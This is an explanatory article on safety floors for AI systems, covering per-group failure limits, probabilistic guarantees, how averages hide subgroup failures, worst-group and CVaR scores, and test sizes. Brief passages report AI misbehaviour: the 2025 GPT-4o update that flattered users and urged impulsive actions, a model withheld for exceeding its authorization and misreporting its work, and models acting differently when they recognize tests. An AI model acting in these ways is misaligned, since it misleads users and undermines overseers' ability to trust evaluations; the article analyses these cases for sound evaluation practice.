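# Minimum Safety Guarantees When AI Systems Are Scored and Selected

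## What a safety floor is and how AI systems are chosen

A safety floor is a minimum level of safety that an AI system must meet, regardless of its other strengths. It is usually a limit on failures, such as at most one harmful answer per hundred questions about self-harm, or one mishandled melanoma per hundred melanoma patients. Each kind of case has its own limit, and a system that exceeds any of them falls below the floor.

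Developers build many versions of an AI system, try them on a limited sample of cases, keep the one that looks best, release it to people whose requests differ from the test questions, and replace it weeks or months later. A safety floor can fail at any of these steps, which makes it harder to check than it would be for a single, unchanging system with a known failure rate.

A few terms make the idea exact. A *candidate*, m, is any version that the developer could choose: a model, a checkpoint saved partway through training, a configuration of prompts and filters. A *group*, g, is a set of cases with its own floor, such as a hazard category, a language or a patient population. The *risk* R_g(m) is the true rate at which candidate m fails on cases from group g, over the whole population of such cases and not only those in a test. The floor is the condition

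R_g(m) ≤ δ_g for every group g,

where δ_g (delta) is the highest failure rate that whoever sets the floor will accept in that group.

The failure rate depends heavily on its denominator. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, study software that reads medical images and recommends an action. They count a failure when a severe case gets a harmful recommendation, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma, and divide by the number of severe cases alone. If they had divided by all patients, a program that mishandled every melanoma would have looked safe in a clinic where one patient in a thousand had the disease.

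A safety floor is a requirement that a model can fail to meet. It is easy to confuse with the "reliability floor" in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which is a measure of a model's consistency on easy questions. The five best models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

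Suppose that a company has 20 candidate assistants and sorts its users' requests into four hazard categories, A to D. It wants at most 1% harmful answers in each category, and it wants to be 95% confident of that before release. Two of the candidates have these true rates of harmful answers:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| Highest accepted rate (δ) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
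| Candidate X | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Candidate Y | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Candidate Y meets the floor. Candidate X is safer than Y in three categories but does not meet the floor in the fourth. The company cannot see these rates. It has only test results and a *selection rule*, the procedure that picks one candidate from several, usually the one with the highest score.

### Floors and weighted scores

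Many published scores are weighted averages. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark for the security of code that language models write. Its scoring protocol averages the test cases within each scenario, giving more weight to more severe flaws, and then averages across scenarios with a second set of weights. A severe failure lowers the score more than a mild one, but enough success elsewhere will still offset it. The benchmark also reports a score for each scenario and each programming language, so users can apply a safety floor to those scores.

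Other schemes attach a hard limit to the average. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI in caregiving relationships, computes a weighted score from 0 to 100 and then sets it to zero if a single turn triggers an "autofail" condition. How strict this rule is depends on the length of the test. A system that fails on average once in 200 turns will usually pass a test of 20 turns but almost never one of 1,000. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) limits the rate of unsafe actions instead. A rate of 0.20 or more puts a system in the lowest safety band and marks it unsuitable for deployment. This limit is lenient, since a system can act unsafely 19% of the time without reaching it.

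The same choice comes up in training. An algorithm normally maximizes one objective, so a user who wants to prevent some behaviour has to add a penalty and guess its size. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes and found that an algorithm with such a penalty often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. Their own algorithm, which kept the safety constraint separate from the objective, never did so in 200 trials.

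Enforcing a safety floor can make a system perform worse on other measures. On chest radiographs from the COVID-19 pandemic, Li and Yu's method cut harmful recommendations in severe cases from 4.68% to 0.54%, but the average cost of its recommendations, on a scale that experts had specified, rose from 0.391 to 1.181. A developer that enforces a floor will therefore sometimes reject the candidate that is better at its job. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it declined to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding "laziness", and the new model had improved on the latter. The reported statement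 does not include a figure for the required standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell.

### Absolute and relative floors

The company's 1% threshold is an absolute floor because it doesn't depend on how other systems perform. A relative floor compares a candidate with something else, most often the version already in use, which is then called the *reference version*. The diabetes simulation used a relative constraint, which required a high probability that the algorithm would not output a treatment policy under which low blood sugar was more common than under the patient's initial policy.

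*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses both fixed and relative thresholds. Its top grade, "Excellent", requires that at most 0.1% of a system's responses violate the benchmark's standard. The lower grades depend on how the system's violation rate compares with that of a reference system. Half the reference rate or less earns "Very Good", and three times the rate or more earns "Poor". The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring systems among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time, so that the same relative grade will require a safer system.

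Relative floors are useful when nobody can say what rate is acceptable but everybody agrees that it should not get worse. Their weakness is that they allow any faults the reference system already has. If the company had already deployed candidate X, a new version with 7% harmful answers in category D would meet the relative floor there, even though that rate is seven times what the absolute floor allows.

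### What "guarantee" means

Thomas and colleagues concede that it is in general impossible to guarantee that a machine-learning system will never misbehave. A finite test can support a weaker statement that has at most probability ε (epsilon) of being false, as long as its stated assumptions hold. Throughout this field, "guarantee" refers to this weaker kind of statement.

The numbers δ and ε are easy to mix up because both are small and both concern something going wrong. The failure rate δ, which is 1% for the company, bounds how often a system gives harmful answers. The error probability ε, which is 5%, bounds the chance that a lucky sample of test cases leads the company to declare a floor met when it is not. The 5% is neither a share of answers nor the chance that a candidate that has passed is unsafe. If all 20 candidates were unsafe, for example, every pass would be false. The value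 of ε also doesn't indicate how far above 1% the true failure rate is when a false pass happens.

Notation adds to the confusion because papers use the same symbol for different quantities. Li and Yu write δ for the failure rate and ε for the error probability. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for finding model settings that keep risk below a limit, uses α for the tolerated risk and δ for the error probability. Thomas and colleagues also use δ for the error probability. A "δ of 5%" can therefore mean either that a system may fail in 5% of cases or that a test may mislead 5% of the time.

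Guarantees also differ in strength. *Learn then Test* gives a high-probability guarantee, written in the company's symbols as P(R ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε, where the probability is over the random draw of the test cases. If no setting can pass, the method returns none. *CARE* (2026), which presents a safety layer for AI summaries of medical documents, uses a weaker guarantee against hallucinations (invented content), one that holds on average. Each summary has a loss between 0 and 1 that measures its harm, and making the layer's threshold stricter never increases this loss. For each threshold, the procedure adds up the losses on n calibration documents, adds 1 as though the next document were a total failure, and divides by n + 1. It then picks the most lenient threshold at which the result stays within the limit α. This keeps the expected loss on the next document within α.

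"Expected" here means averaged over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. Suppose half of those samples lead to a system with a 0.2% failure rate and the other half to one with a 1.8% rate. The average is 1%, so a guarantee of 1% on average holds, but half of the possible systems break a 1% floor. A floor should therefore use the high-probability form of the guarantee. *CARE* switches to *Learn then Test* for its second problem, omissions from the summary, because that problem involves choosing two settings at once and the simpler rule no longer applies.

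Either kind of guarantee can also cover the wrong population. A floor needs a guarantee for each group, because one that holds for all cases together may leave risk uncontrolled in rare or high-stakes groups. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) aims to narrow this gap.

The guarantees depend heavily on their assumptions. *Learn then Test* assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from one fixed population, the same one on which the risk is defined. The rule in *CARE* requires slightly less, only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Li and Yu require that the list of candidates be complete before anyone looks at the test outcomes, and they warn that adding candidates after some have failed would need a new argument. The guarantees also assume that the answers were graded correctly, though people seldom write this down. MLCommons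 judged that errors by its automated evaluator were the largest source of uncertainty in its grades.

A sound procedure makes no safety claim when there is too little evidence for one. One of Li and Yu's test sets had 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and their system mishandled none of them. Yet they did not certify an error rate below 5% for that group, although they did for severe cases as a whole. The lack of certification means that the system's safety for those patients is still unknown, not that it is dangerous for them.

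### From a pool of candidates to an updated system

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT passed through every stage at which a safety floor can fail. The update made the assistant markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the update.

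The problem began with how OpenAI built candidate models. It tested many small training changes independently and then combined them into one model. Each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Evidence that each change meets a safety floor therefore doesn't show that the combined model does.

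The combined model then went through evaluations, some of which could block a launch. The ones that could dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. A floor protects only the groups on its list. Existing tests also have faults. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and catalogued 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. They found significant risk in all 26.

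A small group of users then tried the model and liked it, while some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision. Because there was no limit on sycophancy that the model had to meet, the testers' doubts were just weighed against the other evidence. Selection also introduces bias even when every test is sound, because the best-scoring candidate tends to owe part of its score to luck (the winner's curse).

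Release exposes a system to cases that no one tested. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Flattery shows up quickly across millions of conversations, but OpenAI's more recent *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It also reports that models can behave differently when they recognize a test, though not always in the expected direction. Models that often reasoned about being tested, for example, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases.

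A company can deploy a model internally before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. A safety floor that applies only at public release does not cover the company's own use of the model.

The cycle then starts again with each update. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and each produced a new candidate that the old tests had not measured. Developers run fixed sets of tests on successive versions to catch regressions, but these tests detect only problems that someone has thought to include.

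### Selective evaluation

At several of these stages, somebody decides what to run, count and publish. *Selective evaluation* means including only some of the possible candidates, tests or cases. There is often a good reason for it, but anyone calculating the guarantee for a safety floor has to account for the selection, which they can't do if nobody discloses it.

Selection of candidates is the best documented form. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It found that a few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. There was no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which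 competes on the same leaderboard.

A developer selects among tests when it runs ten benchmarks and reports only the seven that went well, or reruns one until it gets a result it likes. Dropping a test can also be right. The *Unified Evaluation Framework* voids a benchmark when its measure of contamination, the leakage of test material into training, reaches 0.40. It then marks the ability as not assessed, so readers can see the gap. This last step is essential for a safety floor because a group without a valid test has not passed.

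Biased selection of cases is harder to spot. An assistant that declines every difficult question can show a very low failure rate on the questions it answers, so some certification methods set a minimum answer rate as well as a limit on errors. Selection can also raise the measured failure rate. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for situations in which its models misbehave, and the agents adjust the situation after each attempt. The share of attempts that succeed may be far higher than the failure rate in ordinary use, so it cannot stand in for R_g(m), but the search can reveal a kind of failure that has no floor yet.

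## How averages hide failures, and what can be reported instead

In the running example, candidate X breaks the floor only in category D, which makes up 1% of traffic. Its failure rate over all traffic is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 8% = 0.179%,

or about 0.18%. Candidate Y, with the same rate in every category, averages 0.5%. A company that keeps the candidate with the lowest average will keep X, whose rate in D is eight times the limit, and discard Y, which meets the floor everywhere. More testing would not help, because these are the true rates.

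How much an average can hide depends on the size of the group. Write w_g for group g's share of traffic and r for the average risk, which is the sum of w_g × R_g over all groups. No term in that sum is negative, so w_g × R_g cannot exceed r, and therefore

R_g ≤ r / w_g.

A group reaches this limit when it contains all of the failures. Given X's average, the rate in category A, which is 70% of traffic, must be below 0.26%, but the rate in D could be as high as 17.9%. Given Y's average, the rate in D could be 50%. A system could fail on every request from a group that makes up one request in a thousand and still have an average of 0.1%. To guarantee its 1% floor in D from the average alone, the company would need an average of 0.01%, or one harmful answer in 10,000.

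Changing the weights moves the limit but does not remove it. X loses to Y once D counts for more than about 5.1% of the score, five times its share of traffic. With equal weights for the four categories, X has an average failure rate of 2.08% and Y has 0.5%, so Y wins. But if the company had sorted its requests into 20 equally weighted categories, and X failed 8% of the time in one and 0.1% in the others, X would average 0.495% and win again.

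### Better models that do worse on part of the data

The arithmetic gives the most that an average can hide. The best evidence of how much averages hide in practice comes from image and text classifiers. Researchers had noticed that models which score higher on data like their training data usually also score higher on data from a new source, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If the pattern held for every kind of case, a developer could pick the most accurate model on familiar data and expect it to be the best choice for everyone. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the new data where the pattern reverses.

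For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and measured each one's accuracy on further cases from the familiar sources. They then ran every model on data from a new source and recorded which cases it got right. Their method, OODSelect, gives each new case j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimize

corr(a, b(s)) + λ (S − Σ s_j)².

Here, a lists the models' accuracies on familiar data, b(s) lists their accuracies on the new data, weighted by s, S is the number of cases to select, and λ sets the penalty for selecting more or fewer than S. The method first transforms both sets of accuracies to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. A correlation near 1 means that models that do better on familiar data also do better on the selected cases, while a correlation near −1 means that they do worse on them. The method does not require anyone to categorize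 the cases.

A search over that many possible subsets could easily turn up a fluke, so the researchers used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to tune the search and the last 20% to measure the correlation. The table shows the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| New data | Cases | Largest subset | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
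|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another institution | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments about other identity groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photos of objects from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
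| Wild animals at another camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The reversal is sharpest in smaller subsets of the chest X-rays. In one subset of 30,000 images, 42% of the new data, the correlation is −0.99. Over all 71,433 images it is 0.85, so a hospital looking only at the total would conclude that the model that did better on familiar data would also do better on its own patients.

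The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few outliers cannot dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions hold under this measure, and for most of the datasets they do. But for the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive at these subset sizes, which makes the reversal there doubtful.

Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the cases that models most often got wrong mostly had correlations near zero, which helps rule out hard or mislabelled cases as the sole explanation for the reversal. This evidence is weaker for hospital 5, where the correlation fell to about −0.5 at some subset sizes. The reversal also persisted, though more weakly, when the models used for the search and those used for measurement had entirely different architectures.

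It is harder to say what the selected cases have in common. At the wildlife camera site, the selected photos show animals partly hidden or caught by infrared, while the rest resemble the training photos, with bobcats centred in daylight. On the chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining and an enlarged central chest cavity. But one such label, "Pleural Other", applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images, so a table of results by diagnosis would barely have shown the problem. The researchers also had AI models describe the subsets, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

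These results show how models rank, but a safety floor limits how often they fail, and a model can do worse than its rivals on a subset and still fail rarely enough there. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model" for 6–75% of the new data. That is possible, but the experiments do not show that the top model came last, and a correlation of −0.46 leaves plenty of room for exceptions. The tests on held-out models show that the pattern extends to new models of similar kinds, but they used the same cases that the search had picked, so the share of a new group of patients that would be affected is unknown.

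It is also unclear how far this applies to general-purpose models. The researchers tested models that handle both images and text, without training them for the task. Accuracy on familiar data and on the selected cases rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution against reading this as robustness, because neither set of data was familiar to those models in the relevant sense, unless their training had included the public datasets, in which case both were.

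### Preferences that change with language

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues sorted votes from LMArena, the chatbot leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Chinese or Russian. For some pairs of models, the winner depended heavily on the language. For the five most disputed pairs, two different language groups picked at random, in proportion to their votes, had a 42% to 47% chance of preferring opposite models. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular than Claude Opus 4 Thinking outside English, although Claude was stronger overall.

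The researchers then asked which models someone should use, given these votes. They started with the "maximal lottery", a set of probabilities for drawing a model at random. Let M_ij be the margin by which model i beats model j, as a share of their direct comparisons, and p_i the probability of drawing model i. The lottery's probabilities maximize the smallest value of Σ p_i M_ij over all rivals j. On average, no single rival then wins more than half of the votes against the drawn model. With all languages pooled, the lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 1.

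Khalaf and colleagues next maximized the win rate in whichever language group was worst off. This spread the weight over four models, with 36.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% on DeepSeek R1, 27.4% on an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7% on Claude Opus 4. On votes not used in the calculation, the worst-off groups gained and the best-served groups lost a little. The results were also more stable, with the gap between win rates on the votes used in the calculation and on fresh votes shrinking from roughly 6 percentage points to about 2.

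The votes record which answers people liked in 2025, so they don't directly measure harm. Drawing models at random would also be a poor way to meet a safety floor, because the risk of a mixture is the average of its members' risks, weighted by how often each is used. If the company sent 10% of its traffic to X and 90% to Y, the rate of harmful answers in D would be 1.25%, still over the limit. But the vote data do show that picking one winner from pooled votes can hide groups of users who would choose differently.

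### The same question, asked again

Averages also hide differences between individual questions. A language model can answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so a score based on single attempts mixes questions the model always gets right with some it often gets wrong. *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, separates these questions. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each containing an original question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, 16 right answers in all.

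The five best models passed an average of 85.8% of families. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for individual models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding on 97.8% of single tries and passing 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. The top five passed every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so the problem was rarely a complete lack of ability.

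The drop from 97.8% to 92.4% is smaller than chance alone would produce. If Astra's errors had fallen at random on 2.2% of its answers, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of families (0.978 to the 16th power), so its errors must have clustered. In the 7.6% of families that it failed, an average of about 29% of its answers were wrong (2.2% divided by 7.6%), or between four and five out of 16. The overall error rate of 2.2% therefore describes hardly any of the families, because most had no errors and a few had many.

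Clustering of errors also matters for estimates of longer tasks. Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if the errors compound. With independent errors and 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps. If the errors were clustered, more tasks would succeed, but certain tasks would fail repeatedly.

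The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, so these percentages are not failure rates for easy questions in general. If all five models erred independently at the same rate, a question with a 1% error rate would have an 18% chance of being kept, and one with a 10% error rate would have an 88% chance. The exam therefore over-represents questions that AI models tend to get wrong. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but a company could not use the result to check a floor.

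The make-up of the test, like the filter, is a reason to interpret results by group with care. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. But 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, included images, so prompts with images would have accounted for more than half of the errors even if they had been no harder than text-only prompts. To compare the groups, a reader needs the error rate within each one.

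*Humanity's First Exam* still averages over families. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) is stricter and counts a benchmark as passed only if the model scores 100%. The hardest benchmark a model passes marks its "reliability frontier". Under this standard, one wrong answer in the key would fail a perfect model, so the paper uses revised versions of existing benchmarks.

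### Scores that focus on the worst results

The simplest alternative to an average is the result for the worst group. For failure rates this is the maximum,

max over g of R_g,

and for accuracy it is the corresponding minimum. When every group has the same limit δ, this maximum is at most δ exactly when the whole floor holds. If the limits differ, the company can divide each risk by its own limit and check that the largest ratio, R_g/δ_g, is no more than 1. The maximum is also the average risk under the least favourable traffic, with every request coming from the worst group, so it does not depend on the traffic mix.

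A score based only on the worst group does not change when other groups improve. A less strict summary is the mean of the k worst groups. For X, the two worst categories average (8% + 0.1%)/2 = 4.05%, and the three worst average 2.73%. For Y, every such mean is 0.5%.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, works with cases instead of groups. It is the average loss over the worst share q of cases. If ℓ is the loss on a case and E the average over all cases, the same quantity is

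CVaR_q = min over t of { t + E[max(ℓ − t, 0)] / q },

where the best t is the loss at which the worst share begins. With q = 100% this is the ordinary average, and as q shrinks it approaches the worst case.

CVaR adds information only if the losses have more than two values, for instance because they measure the severity of a harm or the probability that the system fails on a particular prompt. If a harmful answer counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, and the average risk r is below q, then the worst fraction q of answers contains every harmful one, and CVaR equals r/q. At q = 5%, this multiplies both averages by 20, giving 3.6% for X and 10% for Y, so X wins again.

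If the loss on each request is the failure rate of its category, the worst 1% of X's traffic is category D, with a CVaR of 8%. The worst 5% is D plus four percentage points of other traffic, and its average is (1 × 8% + 4 × 0.1%)/5 = 1.68%. The average for the worst 10% is 0.89%, which is already below the company's limit. Y's CVaR is 0.5% at every level.

| Summary of harmful answers | X | Y | Lower score |
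|---|---|---|---|
| Average over traffic | 0.18% | 0.5% | X |
| Equal-weight average of categories | 2.08% | 0.5% | Y |
| Worst category | 8% | 0.5% | Y |
| Mean of the two worst categories | 4.05% | 0.5% | Y |
| Mean of the three worst categories | 2.73% | 0.5% | Y |
| CVaR, worst 5% of traffic | 1.68% | 0.5% | Y |
| CVaR, worst 10% of traffic | 0.89% | 0.5% | Y |
| CVaR, worst 20% of traffic | 0.495% | 0.5% | X |

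All of these except the worst category are averages, so they have the same weakness in milder form. A mean of the k worst groups allows a risk of up to k times that mean in one of them. With CVaR, if a group's share w is smaller than q, its risk can be as high as CVaR × q/w. Anyone using CVaR to protect a group therefore has to choose q before seeing the results, and make it no larger than the smallest share of any group that matters.

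### Small groups give noisy answers

The rates so far have been true rates, but a company sees only test results. The worst observed rate is usually higher than the worst true rate, because it comes from whichever group was unluckiest in the test. Suppose the company tests Y on 100 prompts in each of the four categories. Y's true rate is 0.5% in every category, yet there is an 87% chance that at least one category will show a harmful answer, and so an observed rate of 1% or more. The worst observed rate will average about 1.2%. With 20 categories of 100 prompts each, it would average about 2.1% for the same system.

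Worst-group accuracy scores are biased downward. A developer who reports results for 20 groups will look less safe than one who reports four, which rewards reporting less. Worst-group scores are therefore comparable only between systems tested on the same groups with similar numbers of cases.

A test can also make a system look safer for a small group than it is. If the company draws 1,000 test prompts in proportion to traffic, only about 10 will come from D. X fails on 8% of such prompts, so it has a 43% chance of getting through all 10 without a harmful answer. The company should therefore test far more prompts from D than a proportional sample would include, and report an upper confidence bound on each group's failure rate.

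CVaR has the same problem, but more severely. Y might have a 0.5% chance of failing on every prompt. If the company tries 1,000 prompts once each, about five will fail, and the worst 5% will appear to have a failure rate of 10%. The company needs to try each prompt repeatedly, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, to distinguish prompts that are more likely to fail from those that failed by chance.

### Choosing a model by its worst group

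Machine-learning researchers often use worst-group accuracy to choose a model as well as to report on it. They set aside validation data, which is not used to train the model, and label each case with its group. They then calculate every saved checkpoint's accuracy in each group and keep the checkpoint whose lowest group accuracy is highest. If the validation results matched the true rates, this rule would choose Y over X.

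A standard example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting photos of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most of the waterbirds appear over water, so a model can do well on average by looking at the background. It will then misclassify waterbirds over land, but there are too few of them to affect the average much. One response is to train the model on whichever group currently has the highest loss. That requires a group label for every training example, which can be too expensive for a large dataset.

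*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not use group labels in the main part of training. It measures how clearly each example belongs to its own class rather than the nearest other class, and splits the training data at the median. Examples that contradict the shortcut, such as a waterbird over land, tend to end up in the less clear half. The model then learns to use features that work in both halves.

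Choosing a checkpoint takes more care because the last layer of the network, which turns its features into a decision, may rely on the background even when the features also describe the bird. Wang and colleagues therefore freeze each checkpoint, fit a new last layer on validation data that represent all groups equally, and only then compare worst-group accuracy. If they compared the checkpoints before refitting, they might discard the one that would be best afterwards. Similarly, if the company plans to add a content filter to its assistant, it should compare the candidates with the filter in place.

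The method reached an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The figures for the other methods come from their own papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gain.

*ProME* avoids group labels in training but still needs them on the validation data, to refit the last layer and choose the final model. Without them, a developer cannot calculate worst-group accuracy. The developer could use groups inferred by an algorithm instead, and Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the worst risk across their two inferred halves. That bound carries over to a real group only if the group's cases are distributed much like those in one of the halves, which nobody can check without labels. If a group makes up 2% of a half whose average risk is 0.3%, the group's own risk could be as high as 15%. Labelling a modest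 validation set costs far less than labelling all of the training data, and developers need those labels to set a floor for a named group.

Having many groups creates a further difficulty. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, built image datasets in which each of 20 subjects appears in 20 visual styles, giving 400 groups per dataset. The ranking of training methods changed as the number of groups grew. With many groups, choosing model settings by the average accuracy of the several worst groups led to better accuracy in the single worst group than choosing by that group's accuracy directly.

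A developer can improve the worst group by giving it less weight when choosing between candidates, probably because this reduces the effect of sampling noise. Suppose that two candidates each have three weak groups and never fail elsewhere. One fails 10% of the time in each weak group and the other 20%, and there are 20 validation cases per group. If the developer compares the worst observed groups and tosses a coin to break ties, it will choose the less safe candidate about 11% of the time. If it compares the means of the three worst groups, that falls to about 6%, because the comparison uses 60 informative cases per candidate instead of only the 20 from the group with the worst observed result.

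Averaging the worst groups has an advantage only when several groups are weak. A candidate with failure rates of 8%, 0.1% and 0.1% in its three worst groups has a mean of 2.73%, so it would rank above a candidate with 3% in all three, even though one of its groups is far more dangerous. The mean of the worst groups is a reasonable way to rank candidates when there are many small groups, but each group still has to pass its own limit before release.

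### Groups that nobody listed

However finely a list divides requests into groups, the limit r/w applies again inside each group. Y's rate in category D is 0.5%. If 1% of the requests in D are in a particular language, Y could give harmful answers to half of them and still have that rate. Crossing the four hazard categories with 20 languages and five age bands would give 400 groups, most of them too small to test well. These groups would still miss other differences, such as whether a photo of a bobcat was taken in infrared or in daylight.

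Methods such as OODSelect can search for weak spots without a list, but Salaudeen and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of models per dataset to estimate their correlations reliably, and the company has 20 candidates. A more practical option is to group the prompts that a candidate failed and look for something they share. CVaR can also help without group labels if the company has tried each prompt often enough to estimate its failure probability. It then covers every set of prompts, named or not, that makes up at least a share q of the traffic, but gives little information about smaller sets.

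The company should test a group found in this way on new data. If it searches 1,000 test results for the cluster with the most failures, the failure rate in that cluster will be too high, for the same reason that the worst of many groups looks worse than it is. And if it builds a new test entirely from prompts that X failed, X will score worse than an equally unsafe candidate with different weaknesses. The company should instead describe the suspected group in words, collect new prompts that fit the description without regard to how any candidate answers them, and set a floor for the group if the problem also appears in the new prompts.

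Publishing results by group would let outsiders do some of this work. An average of 0.18% alone does not show them that category D exists. For each group, they need the number of cases, the number of failures, and an account of how the cases were chosen. They can then calculate any of the summaries above, use their own weights, and see which groups are missing.

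## How much testing a floor requires

An upper confidence bound for category D depends mainly on how many prompts from D the company tests. Suppose the company tests one fixed candidate against the 1% floor in D, with ε at 5% as before. It draws n prompts at random from the requests in D, runs each once and grades the answers. Assume for now that the draws are independent and the grader makes no mistakes.

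### Tests without a failure

If the candidate's true failure rate is p, each case passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A candidate that breaks the floor has a rate above δ, so its chance of a clean result is below (1 − δ)^n. To keep that chance within ε, the company needs (1 − δ)^n ≤ ε, which gives

n ≥ ln(ε) / ln(1 − δ).

For δ = 1% and ε = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the company needs 299 cases without a failure. A floor of 0.1% would take 2,995 cases and one of 0.01% would take 29,956. Reducing the error probability ε requires far fewer extra cases. Cutting it from 5% to 1% raises the number for a 1% floor from 299 to 459.

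All of these cases have to come from D, so a sample in proportion to traffic would need about 29,900 prompts.

When ε = 5% and δ is small, n is roughly 3/δ, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − δ) is close to −δ. Conversely, after n cases without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

### Tests with a few failures

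A test that allows no failures also rejects most good candidates. Candidate Y has a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, but only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. Its chance of doing so in all four categories is about one in 400.

The company can allow some failures if it runs more cases. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound. After k failures in n cases, the upper bound is the rate u at which k or fewer failures would have probability ε:

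Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = ε, summed over i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. With k = 0, this is the formula for a clean test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The observed failure rate is 1.2%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.8%, because a model with that true rate would still have a 5% chance of four or fewer failures. Kaur reports a two-sided interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, which has a higher upper end because it splits the 5% between the two sides. A floor limits only how high the failure rate can be, so the one-sided bound is enough.

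For a 1% floor and ε = 5%, the company could choose any of these tests:

| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance that Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% |
| 1,693 | 10 | 77% |

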